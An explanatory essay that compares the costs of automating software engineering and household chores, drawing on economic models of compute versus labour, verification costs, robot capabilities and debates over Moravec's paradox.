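# The cost structure of AI labour: why software engineering may be automated before household tasks

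## The claim and how the costs are compared

Many people who study artificial intelligence (AI) expect machines to take over software engineering (designing, building and maintaining computer programs) before household tasks (cleaning, cooking and laundry), even though almost any adult can do housework and few can write software. An essay on remote work by the research group Epoch AI argued more broadly that a large share of knowledge work might be automated before physical jobs, since robots able to clean an ordinary suburban house from end to end still appeared to be years away. The writer Holden Karnofsky had earlier argued, in *“Technological unemployment” AI vs. “most important century” AI*, that AI able to do everything successful scientists and engineers do could well arrive before AI that leaves lower-skilled workers unable to sell their labour, because the former might not have to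 match people at certain kinds of motor control and social interaction. Karnofsky suspected that the opposite intuition comes from assuming that what is hard for people is also hard for machines. Roboticists call the mismatch between the two Moravec's paradox.

The claim that software engineering may be automated first has a technical, a cost and an adoption version. In the technical version, some machine can do software engineering to an acceptable standard, at any price, before any machine can do housework. In the cost version, the machine must also do the work for less than a person would. In the adoption version, employers hand over software engineering to machines before households hand over their chores.

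These can become true years apart. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a journalist who covers robotics recalls visiting Starship, a maker of sidewalk delivery robots, six years earlier. The robots worked well, and the journalist wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. In February 2026 Rivière and Denain, in *Where Autonomy Works*, a review of robot capabilities for Epoch AI, still found delivery robots serving only small zones in a handful of cities. The economist Pascual Restrepo draws a related distinction between automation limited by the supply of computing hardware, which advances gradually, and automation that depends on new capabilities, which comes in leaps (Fortune, 2026). A successful demonstration is therefore good evidence for the technical version, but little evidence for the other two unless it comes with a price and a customer.

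"Automated" also needs a qualifier. In partial automation, a machine does some steps of a task and a person does the rest. In supervised automation, the machine does the whole task while a person checks the result or helps when it gets stuck. In full automation, the machine works alone. Epoch AI's essay on remote work describes automation as steady growth in the set of tasks that machines can do, which rarely makes a whole occupation obsolete at once. Another Epoch AI essay, on how close AI is to doing its author's job, counts a task as complete only if the result is good enough to use in practice, and does not equate completing tasks with eliminating a job.

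### What the two kinds of work consist of

Software engineers spend much of their week on work other than writing code. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, lists among their duties working out what users need, designing the parts of a system and planning how they fit together, testing, maintenance and documentation. It also says that writing code is not a developer's primary responsibility.

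Surveys differ on the size of the coding share, mostly because they define "coding" differently. For *Time Warp*, Kumar, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked 484 developers at Microsoft in mid-2024 how they had split their week among sixteen activities. Coding took about 11%, communication and meetings 12%, debugging 9%, designing systems 6% and reviewing colleagues' code 5%. Only 8% of the developers invited had responded, and the company was in the middle of a security drive. Among the 21 participants in *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), writing code took 29% of the week, debugging 14% and running tests 10%. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) gives a range of 11 to 16% from detailed surveys, but also cites a figure above 60% for a definition of coding that includes debugging and reorganising existing code. On the narrow definition, a machine that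 wrote flawless code and did nothing else would automate a rather small part of the job. But almost all of the rest takes place on a screen or in conversation, so software can in principle do it without a body.

Housework does not appear in wage statistics, but Americans spend about six hours on household activities for every ten on paid work. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Average hours per day spent in selected household activities*, people aged 15 and over spent an average of 1.99 hours a day on household activities in 2025 (2.38 for women and 1.58 for men). This included 0.71 hours preparing food and cleaning up afterwards, 0.33 cleaning the interior and 0.17 doing laundry. The rest included gardening, repairs and household management. Paid work and related activities averaged 3.32 hours a day in the Bureau's table for the same year, including people without jobs in the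 average.

Each heading covers several physical jobs. Rivière and Denain define cleaning a kitchen as loading and starting the dishwasher, cleaning other items and putting them away in cabinets and drawers, and removing visible debris from the cooking surfaces, all with ordinary cloths, brushes and sprays. Taking out the trash means removing the bag from its bin, closing it and carrying it to an outdoor bin without tearing it. Their standards are modest. An average person should find the folded laundry satisfactory, and the pasta should not be badly overcooked. The work is demanding because of its variety. A factory can arrange its floor around a robot, but people buy new pans and move the furniture at home, and they will not want to retrain a machine each time. Engineers use the term *transfer* for a robot's ability to cope with objects or places that were not in its training.

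An employer can compare the cost of a coding machine with a salary, but most housework is unpaid. Some households can compare the cost of a robot with a cleaner's bill. More often, they have to compare it with the value of their own time, and they may value an hour of cooking quite differently from an hour of scrubbing. The robot saves its owner little or no time if the owner, rather than someone else, has to stand by and watch it.

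### How a coding agent and a household robot work

A coding agent is a language model that writes, runs and corrects software over many steps with little human input. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce more of it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agent Codex works. The agent program combines the user's request with standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends all of this text to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as running a command or reading a file. The agent program carries out the request, adds the output to the text and sends everything back to the model, sometimes hundreds of times before the task ends. Running a trained model is called *inference*. It uses *compute*, the processing that computer chips do, which customers buy by the hour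 of chip time or by the *token*, a unit of text of about three quarters of an English word. Because the text grows at every step, reprocessing all of it each time would make the total processing grow roughly with the square of the number of steps. Storing and reusing earlier work makes it grow in proportion to the number of steps instead. The costs of a coding agent are developing the model, the chips and electricity for each task, and the time of whoever reviews the code.

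A household robot is a mobile machine with one or more arms, human-shaped or not, that can do several chores in a home. Its control system is increasingly a *robot foundation model*, a large model that learns from broad data, often including robot movements, before engineers adapt it to particular tasks. One common type is the vision-language-action model, which Anthropic describes as turning camera images and an instruction directly into arm movements. Adapting a model takes human labour. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of test tasks explains that somebody steers the robot through a task hundreds of times, and engineers then train a model on the recordings. When working, the robot repeatedly looks and moves, usually with at least part of the processing done by chips on board. Its hands must control force as well as position.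 Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, describes the home robot NEO's tendon-driven hands, which have touch sensing and force control, and concludes that such hardware still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

When a robot gets stuck, a person called a *remote operator* may steer or correct it from a distance. Physical Intelligence (2026), a company that develops robot foundation models, describes two cases of this supervised automation from its partners. Weave's robots fold clothes in a San Francisco laundromat, and remote specialists step in until the folds are presentable. Ultra's robot packed customer orders for a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. If that figure refers to working time, one operator could cover at most 27 such robots, and fewer in practice because calls for help will overlap. The costs of a household robot are thus development, the body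 and its repair, the onboard chips and electricity, and the remote help.

Development costs more per application in robotics. Physical Intelligence notes that someone with an idea for a language app can build on an existing model straight away, while a robotics developer has had to write controllers, set up data pipelines and train models before starting on the application. Every home also needs its own robot, whereas a company can spread the expense of a language model over all its customers and make another copy for almost nothing.

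That body's cost per chore depends on *utilisation*, the share of available hours in which a machine does useful work. Two average American adults spend a combined 2.4 hours or so a day on food, interior cleaning and laundry. Rivière and Denain estimate that robots are two to ten times slower than people at household tasks, and argue that this matters less than it seems because a robot can work unattended. Their argument holds near the faster end of that range, where the chores would take about five hours and an expensive machine would be idle for the rest of the day, but at ten times slower the chores would take 24 hours.

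### Cost per accepted result

The *cost per accepted result* combines all of these costs into a single measure. It is everything a user spends to get one result good enough to keep.

c = F/N + (m + r)/p + d(1 − p)/p

Here F is the fixed cost (development, or the user's share of it, plus any robot body), and N is the number of accepted results over which the user spreads it. Each attempt has a machine cost m and a cost r for human checking or help. A failed attempt does harm d. Each attempt succeeds with chance p, so getting one success takes 1/p attempts on average, of which 1/p − 1, or (1 − p)/p, are failures.

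*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) uses the core of this formula to compare language models. It divides the cost of an attempt by the chance of a correct answer, and compares the result with the cost of hiring a human expert. A model that never succeeds has an infinite cost, so whether a machine can do a task at all becomes a special case of how much the task costs. The measure leaves out fixed costs and the costs of checking and damage, which is reasonable for a question with a known answer, but a robot in a kitchen incurs all three.

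An invented example shows how much the damage term matters. Suppose each attempt costs $1 in machine time and checking combined, a person would charge $5 for the same result, and there are no fixed costs. One machine drafts code, and the user can delete a bad draft at no cost. Another washes delicate dishes and breaks $20 worth each time it fails.

| Chance of success | Cost per accepted result, failures discarded (d = 0) | Cost per accepted result, failures break something (d = $20) |
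|---|---|---|
| 25% | $4.00 | $64.00 |
| 50% | $2.00 | $22.00 |
| 90% | $1.11 | $3.33 |
| 99% | $1.01 | $1.21 |

The machine that drafts code is cheaper than the person even if three drafts in four are useless. Rearranging the formula shows that, with fixed costs at zero and h as the cost of the person, the machine is cheaper when p exceeds (m + r + d)/(h + d), which is 20% for the code and 84% for the dishes. As d grows, the required reliability approaches 100%, however little the machine costs to run. Fixed costs raise the required reliability further, because F/N is subtracted from h.

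Software errors are not always less harmful than household ones. A badly folded shirt can be folded again, although Rivière and Denain point out that the timing involved in cooking can make an error impossible to undo. A coding agent's d is near zero only while the user can discard its work. Codex restricts what its own command tool can do, but Bolin notes that these restrictions do not extend to tools from other suppliers, which must enforce their own. An agent that can alter a company's live records may do far more damage than a robot that breaks a wine glass.

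The formula assumes that someone notices every failure. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) instead assume that workers catch more errors when they put more effort into checking, with diminishing returns. In their illustrative case, the AI succeeds 65% of the time. If checking caught half of the failures, about 21% of the results that passed would be wrong, and the formula would leave out the later cost of those errors. More careful checking lets fewer errors through but raises r. Their model also predicts that a small difference in how well a worker detects errors can abruptly change the best choice from doing the task by hand to delegating it, with or without checks. Delegation can benefit the worker while harming the employer, who bears more of the loss. At home, the person who delegates usually owns the dishes and so bears the loss themselves.

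It also assumes that attempts are independent, so that a failure doesn't change the chance of success on the next try. This is often false. An agent with a 50% success rate may solve half of its tasks every time and the other half never, and then the estimate of two attempts per task is wrong for all of them. A robot that has never managed to fit a sheet will probably fail on the same sheet again. It also has to start each attempt from whatever state the last one left behind, whereas a programmer can restore the original files and run several attempts at once. Erol and colleagues partly address the problem by estimating the chance of success for each question separately and capping the cost at that of a human expert. A firm or household can set a similar limit by giving the task to a person after a few failures, but it will also have paid for the machine's attempts.

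## Economic models of which tasks are automated first

Economists usually model automation as a choice firms make task by task, using a machine where it costs less than a person. In these models, a task's difficulty is a cost, so the order in which firms automate tasks depends on those costs and on wages.

### When compute is cheaper than an hour of labour

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, give a compact version of the rule. A person takes one hour over a task and earns a wage w. The AI-assisted method uses k/γ units of compute at a price p per unit, plus v hours of a person's time to review and correct the result. The compute requirement k differs from task to task and includes retries, while γ measures how efficiently AI uses compute. (Here p is a price. In the formula for cost per accepted result it stood for the chance of success.) AI is the cheaper method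 when

pk/γ + wv < w,

and solving for k gives

k < γ(1 − v)w/p.

Firms give AI every task whose k falls below this cutoff. In the benchmark case, v is 0.2, so each hour of work that AI replaces requires twelve minutes of review. Values of k are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and AI starts out doing a fifth of all tasks, which puts the cutoff at 0.4. A 50% rise in γ would lift the cutoff to 0.6 and AI's share to 30% if wages and the price of compute stayed the same. In the full model they do not, because firms that want more compute bid up its price.

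The cutoff rises in proportion to the wage, so as compute gets cheaper and AI more efficient, firms automate tasks in order of k/[(1 − v)w], lowest first. If a software engineer earns four times as much as a cleaner and both jobs need the same amount of review, firms automate software engineering first unless it needs more than four times as much compute. High pay can thus lead firms to automate a task early even if it is hard for machines.

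Review time has the opposite effect. As v approaches one, the cutoff falls to zero, and no reduction in the price of compute makes the machine worth using. A household robot is in this position if it works at human speed and needs its own full-time operator who earns as much as a cleaner. If a robot takes s times as long as a person and one operator looks after n robots, v is s/n. With one operator per robot and a robot half as fast as a person, v is 2, and the household pays for two hours of labour to save one. With 27 robots per operator, the upper limit implied by the packing robot that Physical Intelligence described, v would be 0.07 for a robot half as fast as a person and 0.37 for one that takes ten times as long. The household could also save money if the operator earns less than a local cleaner, as some remote operators may.

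The rule includes the cost of compute and review but not the cost of the robot's body. Adding a hardware cost of b for each hour of labour replaced changes the cutoff to γ[(1 − v)w − b]/p. Suppose a cleaner charges $25 an hour and v is 0.2. The household then has $20 left for the machine, and a body that costs $10 per hour replaced halves the amount of compute it can afford. A body that costs $20 rules the robot out, even if compute is free. Coding agents have no equivalent of b, but a firm may have to pay up front to fit them into its systems. Esposito and Zhang note that the firm would then also have to expect enough future savings to cover that investment.

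Esposito and Zhang's main result concerns the timing of job losses. In their simulations, AI becomes 50% more efficient and the effort of starting a new product falls by a quarter. If the efficiency gain arrives all at once, paid hours fall by 4.6% immediately and take about three years to recover, because firms can apply a cheaper method to existing work straight away but need time to find more customers and develop new products. If the same gain is spread over seven years, which they consider close to the actual pace of adoption, hours never fall by more than 0.23%. A dip that small could easily go unnoticed in payroll statistics. US data up to early 2026 show no clear difference in job losses between industries with more and less exposure to language models. Esposito and Zhang point out that this is consistent with slow adoption, but also with no effect at all. The absence of mass layoffs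 among programmers is therefore weak evidence about how much of their work AI can do.

### Restrepo's economy of compute

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, takes the comparison between compute and labour to its long-run limit. The model assumes that the economy develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means that people know how to do every kind of valuable work with some finite amount of compute. Each kind of work has its own requirement α, the compute needed to replace one hour of human labour. The total amount of that work is

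X = L + Q/α,

where L is the hours that people spend on it and Q is the compute that the economy devotes to it. An infinite α means that no amount of compute will do.

Restrepo then divides work into two kinds. The economy cannot keep growing without *bottleneck work*. As the economy grows, either the amount of this work or the value of an extra unit of it rises without limit. Likely examples include feeding and sheltering people, producing energy, maintaining infrastructure and advancing science. *Supplementary work* can stay at a fixed level while the rest of the economy grows, without becoming ever more valuable. Restrepo suggests the arts, hospitality, design and customer support as examples.

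Machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work. If only people did one kind of bottleneck work, the amount of it would stay fixed while everything else expanded, and an extra hour of it would eventually be worth any finite amount of compute. This does not apply to supplementary work, which people may keep doing indefinitely because their time costs less than the compute needed to replace them.

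The same reasoning implies that wages depend on the price of compute. Suppose the compute that replaces an hour of bottleneck work costs $3. No employer will pay a person more than $3, since compute would be cheaper. An employer who pays less will lose the worker to a competitor, because each hour of human work frees $3 of compute for other uses. The wage therefore settles at the price of compute multiplied by α. Workers who can do several kinds of work move to the one with the highest α, where they save the most compute. In supplementary work that people still do, wages are below the cost of replacing them with compute.

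Output grows as fast as the stock of compute, but total pay has a ceiling, so the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, tends to zero. Workers as a group still earn at least as much as before AGI, because they could always work together without it and produce what they used to. Restrepo notes that this argument weakens if workers would have to compete with machines for land or energy.

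Restrepo's two paths also automate tasks in different orders. If compute is scarce, the tasks within each skill are automated from the lowest α to the highest. If algorithms are the constraint, each task is automated as soon as someone discovers how, whatever its α. Neither path directly ranks a programmer's tasks against a cleaner's, because the two jobs use different skills and pay different wages. But when compute is scarce, a firm will use it for tasks where α is less than the wage divided by the price of compute. This is Esposito and Zhang's cutoff with no review time and with γ absorbed into α, so the comparison again depends on compute per dollar of wages saved.

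Housework is hard to place in this scheme. Restrepo lists feeding people as a possible bottleneck but hospitality as supplementary work, and home cooking has elements of both. If it is supplementary, people might keep cooking even after robots can do it, because their time costs less than the machine's. The technical version of the claim about housework would then be false in the long run, and the cost version true. Restrepo also assumes that computers can control whatever machinery a task requires, and suggests treating Q as a bundle of energy and compute when the work is physical. The model does not separately account for the price of motors, hands and repairs.

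### Bara's extension and its arithmetic

Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, gives physical work a much higher α than cognitive work. Restrepo's model already lets α vary from task to task, although Bara describes it as assuming that all tasks cost the same to automate. Bara's model differs from Restrepo's by letting α be infinite for some physical bottlenecks, or by letting the world's compute stop growing. In either case, people keep some essential work permanently. Output in Bara's model depends on cognitive work raised to the power 1 − β and physical work raised to the power β, and workers in the physical bottleneck end up with a fixed share β of all income.

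The paper illustrates the finite case with an economy of two tasks, one cognitive and one physical, each with an exponent of one half. It measures computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. Replacing an hour of cognitive work takes 10^14 FLOP, and replacing an hour of physical work takes 10^21, ten million times as much. People supply 10^9 hours of labour a year. The world has 10^22 FLOP available a year, and this grows by about 22% annually.

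The dates follow from two thresholds. All workers have left cognitive work once total compute reaches 10^14 × 10^9 = 10^23 FLOP a year, ten times the starting amount. At a continuous growth rate of 0.2, this takes ln(10)/0.2 = 11.5 years. Using compute in physical work becomes worthwhile once the total reaches 10^21 × 10^9 = 10^30 FLOP a year, which is 10^8 times the starting amount and takes 92 years.

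The example's starting amount of compute is too low by a factor of about 30 million. Earlier in the paper, Bara estimates global AI capacity at 10^22 FLOPS, where the final S normally means "per second". Restrepo's figure for the world's computers, 10^21 operations per second, is at least in the same region. Bara's example, however, uses 10^22 as the total for a whole year. That is about 3 × 10^14 operations per second, or roughly a third of what one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do. Bara notes that measuring everything per year avoids inconsistencies, but did not convert the number from a per-second rate to a yearly total.

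At 10^22 operations per second, the world performs about 3.2 × 10^29 operations a year. Replacing all the cognitive labour in the example would take ten seconds of that computing capacity, so the first threshold has already been passed. The second threshold is about three times the starting amount, and compute would reach it in under six years even at Bara's growth rate.

That growth rate is also too low. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to late 2026. Epoch AI has found faster growth over longer or earlier periods, about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Bara's figure for the labour supply, on the other hand, is far too small, because a billion hours is the work of only 500,000 full-time employees. About 280 million Americans are 15 or older. Based on averages from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey, they spend about 1.2 × 10^11 hours a year on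 food, interior cleaning and laundry alone. The table keeps Bara's 10^21 FLOP per hour of physical work and changes the other figures one at a time.

| Assumptions | Years from 2025 until compute enters physical work |
|---|---|
| As published | 92 |
| Capacity of 10^22 FLOP per second | 5.8 |
| The same, with compute growing 2.6-fold a year | 1.2 |
| The same, with labour equal to Americans' cooking, cleaning and laundry | 6.2 |
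| The same, with labour equal to 3.5 billion full-time workers | 10.5 |

The order stays the same under all these changes because it follows directly from the assumption that physical work needs more compute. The gap between the two dates changes, and it depends only on the growth rate of compute and the ratio between the two requirements. With a ten-million-fold difference in requirements, the gap shrinks from 81 years to about 17 if compute grows 2.6-fold a year and that pace lasts.

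Bara's table also wrongly puts the labour share at zero in year 100, after the second threshold. In Restrepo's model, the share at that stage equals the compute value of human labour divided by the sum of that value and the actual compute. With Bara's figures this is 10^30/(4.85 × 10^30 + 10^30), or 17%. Once the threshold is crossed, machines start to compete with people in physical work, and the labour share declines gradually from one half.

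The assumed compute requirements are harder to defend than the dates. For physical tasks, Bara cites a range of 10^15 to 10^18 "FLOPS per second" and credits Erdil's (2024) Epoch AI essay *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, whose summary calls its picture of task difficulty speculative. Bara explains the range partly by the need for detailed physics simulations. Engineers may use those to train a robot, but a vision-language-action model need not simulate anything while it works. Including simulation in the requirement treats computation that all robots can share as computation that each robot must repeat every second.

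Bara assumes that a robot needs 10^21 FLOP to replace an hour of human labour. At human speed, that is about 2.8 × 10^17 operations a second, the output of some 280 H100 chips, which would together draw nearly 200 kilowatts. No home robot could carry such a computer. One chip of that class performs 3.6 × 10^18 operations an hour, so a robot running on a single chip would use that many per hour of labour replaced if it worked at human speed, or 3.6 × 10^19 if it worked ten times slower. This is between 28 and 280 times less compute than Bara assumes, depending on the robot's speed.

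The gap between the two kinds of work may be smaller still, because Bara's cognitive figure looks too low. A language model performs roughly two operations per active parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token. At 100 billion active parameters, 10^14 FLOP is enough for 500 tokens, or less than a page of text, which is not much to replace an hour of engineering. If a coding agent instead processes a million tokens to do an hour's work, it uses 2 × 10^17 FLOP. If a robot's model has 5 billion parameters and processes 1,000 tokens' worth of images and instructions ten times a second, it uses 3.6 × 10^17 FLOP an hour. A robot that takes ten hours to do one hour of human work would use ten times as much. Both estimates rest on round numbers, and either could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. On these figures, the physical work needs about 2 to 18 times as much compute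 as the coding, compared with ten million times in Bara's example.

If so, a shortage of compute cannot explain why robots don't clean houses. At one H100-class chip per robot, automating Americans' cooking, cleaning and laundry would take between 4 × 10^29 and 4 × 10^30 FLOP a year, depending on the robots' speed. The world's capacity in 2025 was close to the bottom of that range, and at recent growth rates it would pass the top before the end of 2028. Most of that capacity has other uses, but robots have not taken over even the most valuable part of this work. This suggests that housework is on Restrepo's other path, where firms are waiting for a method that works. The lack of reliable hands and affordable bodies, which the model omits, may also hold robots back.

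### Verification as the limit

In Esposito and Zhang's rule, as compute gets cheaper, the cost of an AI-assisted task falls towards wv, the price of human review, but not below it. At v = 0.2, a task would still cost a fifth of what a person would charge, even if compute were free. Once compute is cheap enough, the tasks automated first are mainly those that need the least checking.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) gives every task two costs. The cost to automate is i/K, where i measures how hard the task is for a machine and K combines compute with accumulated knowledge. The cost to verify is wt/S, where w is the checker's wage, S is the checker's experience, and t is the time before the true quality of the result becomes apparent. This delay may be milliseconds for an error that a compiler catches and years for an investment in a new company. As K grows, the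 cost to automate falls towards zero for every task. The cost to verify falls only if people gain experience or find faster ways to learn whether a result is good.

Firms automate a task when doing so costs less than the wage, and they can afford to check the work when verification costs less than a budget B. These two limits divide tasks into four zones. Tasks that meet both conditions fall in the "safe industrial zone". Tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify fall in the "runaway risk zone", where competition pushes firms to use AI without proper checks. In the other two zones, automation is too expensive, so people keep doing the work whether or not it is cheap to verify.

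This helps to explain why AI spread early in chat, images and short pieces of code, where a user can judge the output in seconds. It is less clear that verification favours software over housework. Almost any adult can judge whether a shirt is folded or a floor is clean. On these definitions, much housework is easy to verify and remains human only because it is expensive to automate. Software is mixed, because a programmer can run tests in seconds but a security flaw or a poor design may take years to come to light. Machines could quickly take over such work without anyone having confirmed that they do it well.

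The model relies mainly on the delay t, which is open to question. A firm does not pay an expert to wait two years to see whether a program has a flaw. Catalini and colleagues reply that the delay measures how long someone remains liable for an undetected error. But the cost of liability should depend on how much damage the error could do, whereas their formula multiplies the delay by the expert's wage. Under this formula, a harmless mistake that surfaces after a year would be more expensive to verify than a kitchen fire that starts within a minute. A fire is easy to notice, but someone has to be able to stop the robot before the damage occurs, and that may require supervision throughout the task.

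Verification can also become easier. Once programmers turn a check into an automatic test, Catalini and colleagues count it as part of the machine's work, and a person has to check only what the tests do not cover. They disagree with models such as Restrepo's mainly about how far this can go. In those models, compute can eventually do all bottleneck work, presumably including checking. Catalini and colleagues argue that AI reviewers tend to share the blind spots of the AI they review, so a firm that relies on them gains confidence faster than accuracy. If that is right, people will keep a role in software for as long as mistakes remain costly. If independent tests or different kinds of AI can catch most errors, v keeps falling and the limit moves further away.

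In their model, one effect could raise v again. People learn to check work by doing that work, and their experience fades without practice. If firms automate the routine tasks that train junior staff, they will later have fewer experts able to review the output, unless they pay for practice in some other form. This could slow the last stages of automation in software more than in housework, where people get plenty of practice at home. The paper derives the effect from assumptions and does not estimate its size.

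### What firms would save on real tasks

The models so far rank tasks by quantities that nobody has measured across the economy. Two studies of computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, give dollar figures for a narrower set of tasks. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg et al., 2024) estimated that only 23% of the wages US firms paid for tasks computer vision could do went to tasks that were worth automating. It compared the wages for each task with the cost of building, running and maintaining a system accurate enough to do it.

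Svanberg and colleagues' best-known example is a small bakery. It employs five bakers at $48,000 a year each, and they spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients by eye. A camera and a trained model might do this instead, saving the bakery at most 5 × $48,000 × 0.06 = $14,400 a year. Svanberg and colleagues judged that a custom system would cost far more, so the bakery would be right to leave the task to the bakers even though a machine could do it. The estimate reflects costs at the time, when a firm with a new task often had to pay for a specially trained model.

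The 2024 study treated automation as all or nothing. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) instead models firms that choose how accurate a system to buy and leave the rest of the task to people. In its experiments, vision models became more accurate with more data, longer training and larger models, but each further gain cost more than the last. A firm should therefore pay for more accuracy only until the next improvement costs more than the labour it saves, which often happens well before the system can work alone.

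They translate accuracy into labour using entropy, which measures the uncertainty left before a decision. Someone who sorts objects into eight equally likely categories faces three bits of uncertainty, since three yes-or-no questions would settle the answer. If a model narrows the choice to two categories, one bit remains. The person would then take about a third as long to decide, if decision time is proportional to uncertainty. A system that is often unsure therefore has value if a person can start from its answer instead of repeating the whole task.

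The study covers 420 tasks in 263 occupations and draws on a survey of 3,778 workers and experts about how accurately each task must be done. When each firm develops its own system, work accounting for about 11% of the pay for these tasks is worth automating, mostly through partial automation. A 2024 study put the figure at 23%. The two studies define the tasks, the required accuracy and the savings differently, and the later one allows for cases in which AI replaces only part of the labour, so the lower estimate does not show that automation became less attractive.

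Both results depend heavily on who pays the fixed costs. These are the F/N term in the cost per accepted result, and a single bakery has few results to spread F over. Suppose a supplier spends $1 million a year to develop and maintain a system for checking ingredients. A bakery that paid this alone would lose nearly all of it. If 1,000 similar bakeries shared the same system, each would pay $1,000 a year and save up to $14,400, less the cost of its own camera and installation.

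Sharing also changes how much of the task is worth automating. Spending an extra $100,000 on accuracy is too expensive for one small firm, but split among a thousand firms it costs each only $100. Li and colleagues find that when one service automates the same task for every firm, the share of pay worth automating rises sharply, and the firms that adopt it usually automate most of the task. Their conclusion that partial automation is often best in the long run may therefore apply more to specialised tasks with few buyers than to tasks where millions of customers pay for the same improvement.

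Coding agents are close to this case of shared costs, because a company can use an existing general model for a new programming task instead of training its own. Li and colleagues expect their computer vision findings to apply to language models, although they did not estimate this. A firm will still stop short of full automation where the last errors are expensive to remove, but it shares most of that cost with the model's other users.

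Sharing of this kind spreads the cost of training a household robot, but not the cost of its body. A household can lower the body's cost per chore only by giving the robot more to do or by sharing it with others. Weave's folding robots can serve many households from one laundromat because customers bring their clothes to it, whereas a shared robot that cleans kitchens would have to travel between homes.

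## Why physical skill has been harder for machines than programming

If robotics lacks a working method rather than enough compute, there must be a reason researchers found one for programming first. The best-known explanation is based on evolution. Others are based on the supply of training data, the ease of checking a program, and the difficulty of simulating a kitchen.

### The argument from evolution

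In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make a computer match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. He explained this by evolution. The sensory and motor parts of the human brain are the product of about a billion years of it, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. People are so good at seeing and moving that both feel effortless, while reasoning feels hard because they have not yet mastered it. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) adds that people are largely unaware of how complex their own thinking is, and so misjudge which parts will be easy to build.

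Erdil thought this explanation captured something important but was incomplete. Basic communication is also an old skill, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil's own explanation starts with the size of the genome. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, which would need 100 terabytes at one byte each. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which Erdil counts as 400 megabytes, though at two bits per pair it would be 750. Either way, the genome is more than 100,000 times too small to specify the connections. Evolution must instead have shaped the brain's layout, its learning rules and some basic instincts, and each person learns the rest.

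Erdil estimates that the brain performs between 10^14 and 10^16 operations a second, which comes to between 10^23 and 10^25 operations over the billion or so seconds before the age of 30. The largest AI models use at least as much compute in training and are trained on far more data. Where people still do better, the brain must therefore have better algorithms.

Natural selection works slowly, so Erdil expects it to have produced the best algorithms for skills that are both old and valuable for survival and reproduction. Perception and movement meet both conditions. Communication is old, but being good at it gives an individual little advantage when the rest of its species is bad at it, and general reasoning is too recent.

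Strong selection for an ability also leaves people with similar levels of it. Nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as another person's, but one mathematician may be ten times as productive as another. Erdil suggests that people judge a task's difficulty by the gap between ordinary and excellent performers, which makes heavily optimised skills look easy. We can forecast that machines should take over a task earlier the wider the gap between the median person and the best after equal training. Tasks should also be automated early if a machine can train on much more data than a person sees in a lifetime.

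On this basis, Erdil expects four kinds of work to be automated first: the abstract parts of mathematics and science, software engineering, art that needs no physical skill, and much of senior management. Software engineering is new, offers no reproductive advantage and has plenty of training data, and top engineers are substantially better than typical ones. The work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons comes later. Teachers and pharmacists work in person but need little dexterity, so they do not belong in this later group. Erdil does not mention housework, but cooking and cleaning seem to belong with plumbing.

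The argument has a gap. If the genome has room only for a general design, one might expect a better learning algorithm to help with reasoning as much as with movement. Erdil answers that the brain runs several algorithms, only some of which beat their AI counterparts. But the main evidence that the movement algorithms are better is that machines move badly, which is what the theory is meant to explain. Erdil concedes that this evidence is not decisive.

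Readers also disputed whether physical skill varies so little. In the comments on Erdil's essay, one cited Olympic gymnasts and professional basketball players as counterexamples. Another replied that the best runners finish a marathon in about two hours and an untrained person can walk it in about nine, whereas an ordinary chess player given 4.5 times as long to think as the best players would still lose to them. That comparison concerns endurance more than dexterity. Surgery seems to fit the rule poorly, because some surgeons are presumably much better than others with the same training, yet Erdil expects the job to resist automation. However, Erdil treats variation as only one signal among several.

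*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) applied the theory to 19,000 tasks from O*NET, a US government database of what workers do in each occupation. A language model scored each task on how much performance varies, how much it relies on knowledge that is hard to put into words, how much data exists, and how large the brain's algorithmic advantage is. Management, science and engineering came out as most exposed to automation, and maintenance, agriculture and construction as least. The scores correlate at 0.72 with an earlier index based on estimates of how much time GPT-4 could save. They show what the theory implies for the whole economy, but Schaal did not test the theory by comparing them with what machines went on to do. Both indices use ratings by language models, and these ratings may reflect the same assumptions about physical work.

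### Whether there is a pattern to explain

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects to the paradox itself in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology in early 2026. Testing it properly would mean taking a fair sample of tasks, rating how hard each is for people and for machines, and checking whether tasks that are harder for people tend to be easier for machines. Narayanan argues that nobody has done this, and that researchers instead focus on tasks they find interesting. They seldom discuss tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as measuring the brightness of an image, or hard for both, such as predicting which songs will be hits.

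This selection can produce an apparent paradox even when difficulty for people and difficulty for machines are unrelated. Suppose 400 tasks are divided evenly among the four combinations of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for machines. Anyone who ignores the tasks that are easy for both or hard for both is left with 200 tasks, each easy for one and hard for the other. An earlier essay, *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic*, similarly concluded that the two kinds of difficulty are poorly aligned rather than opposite.

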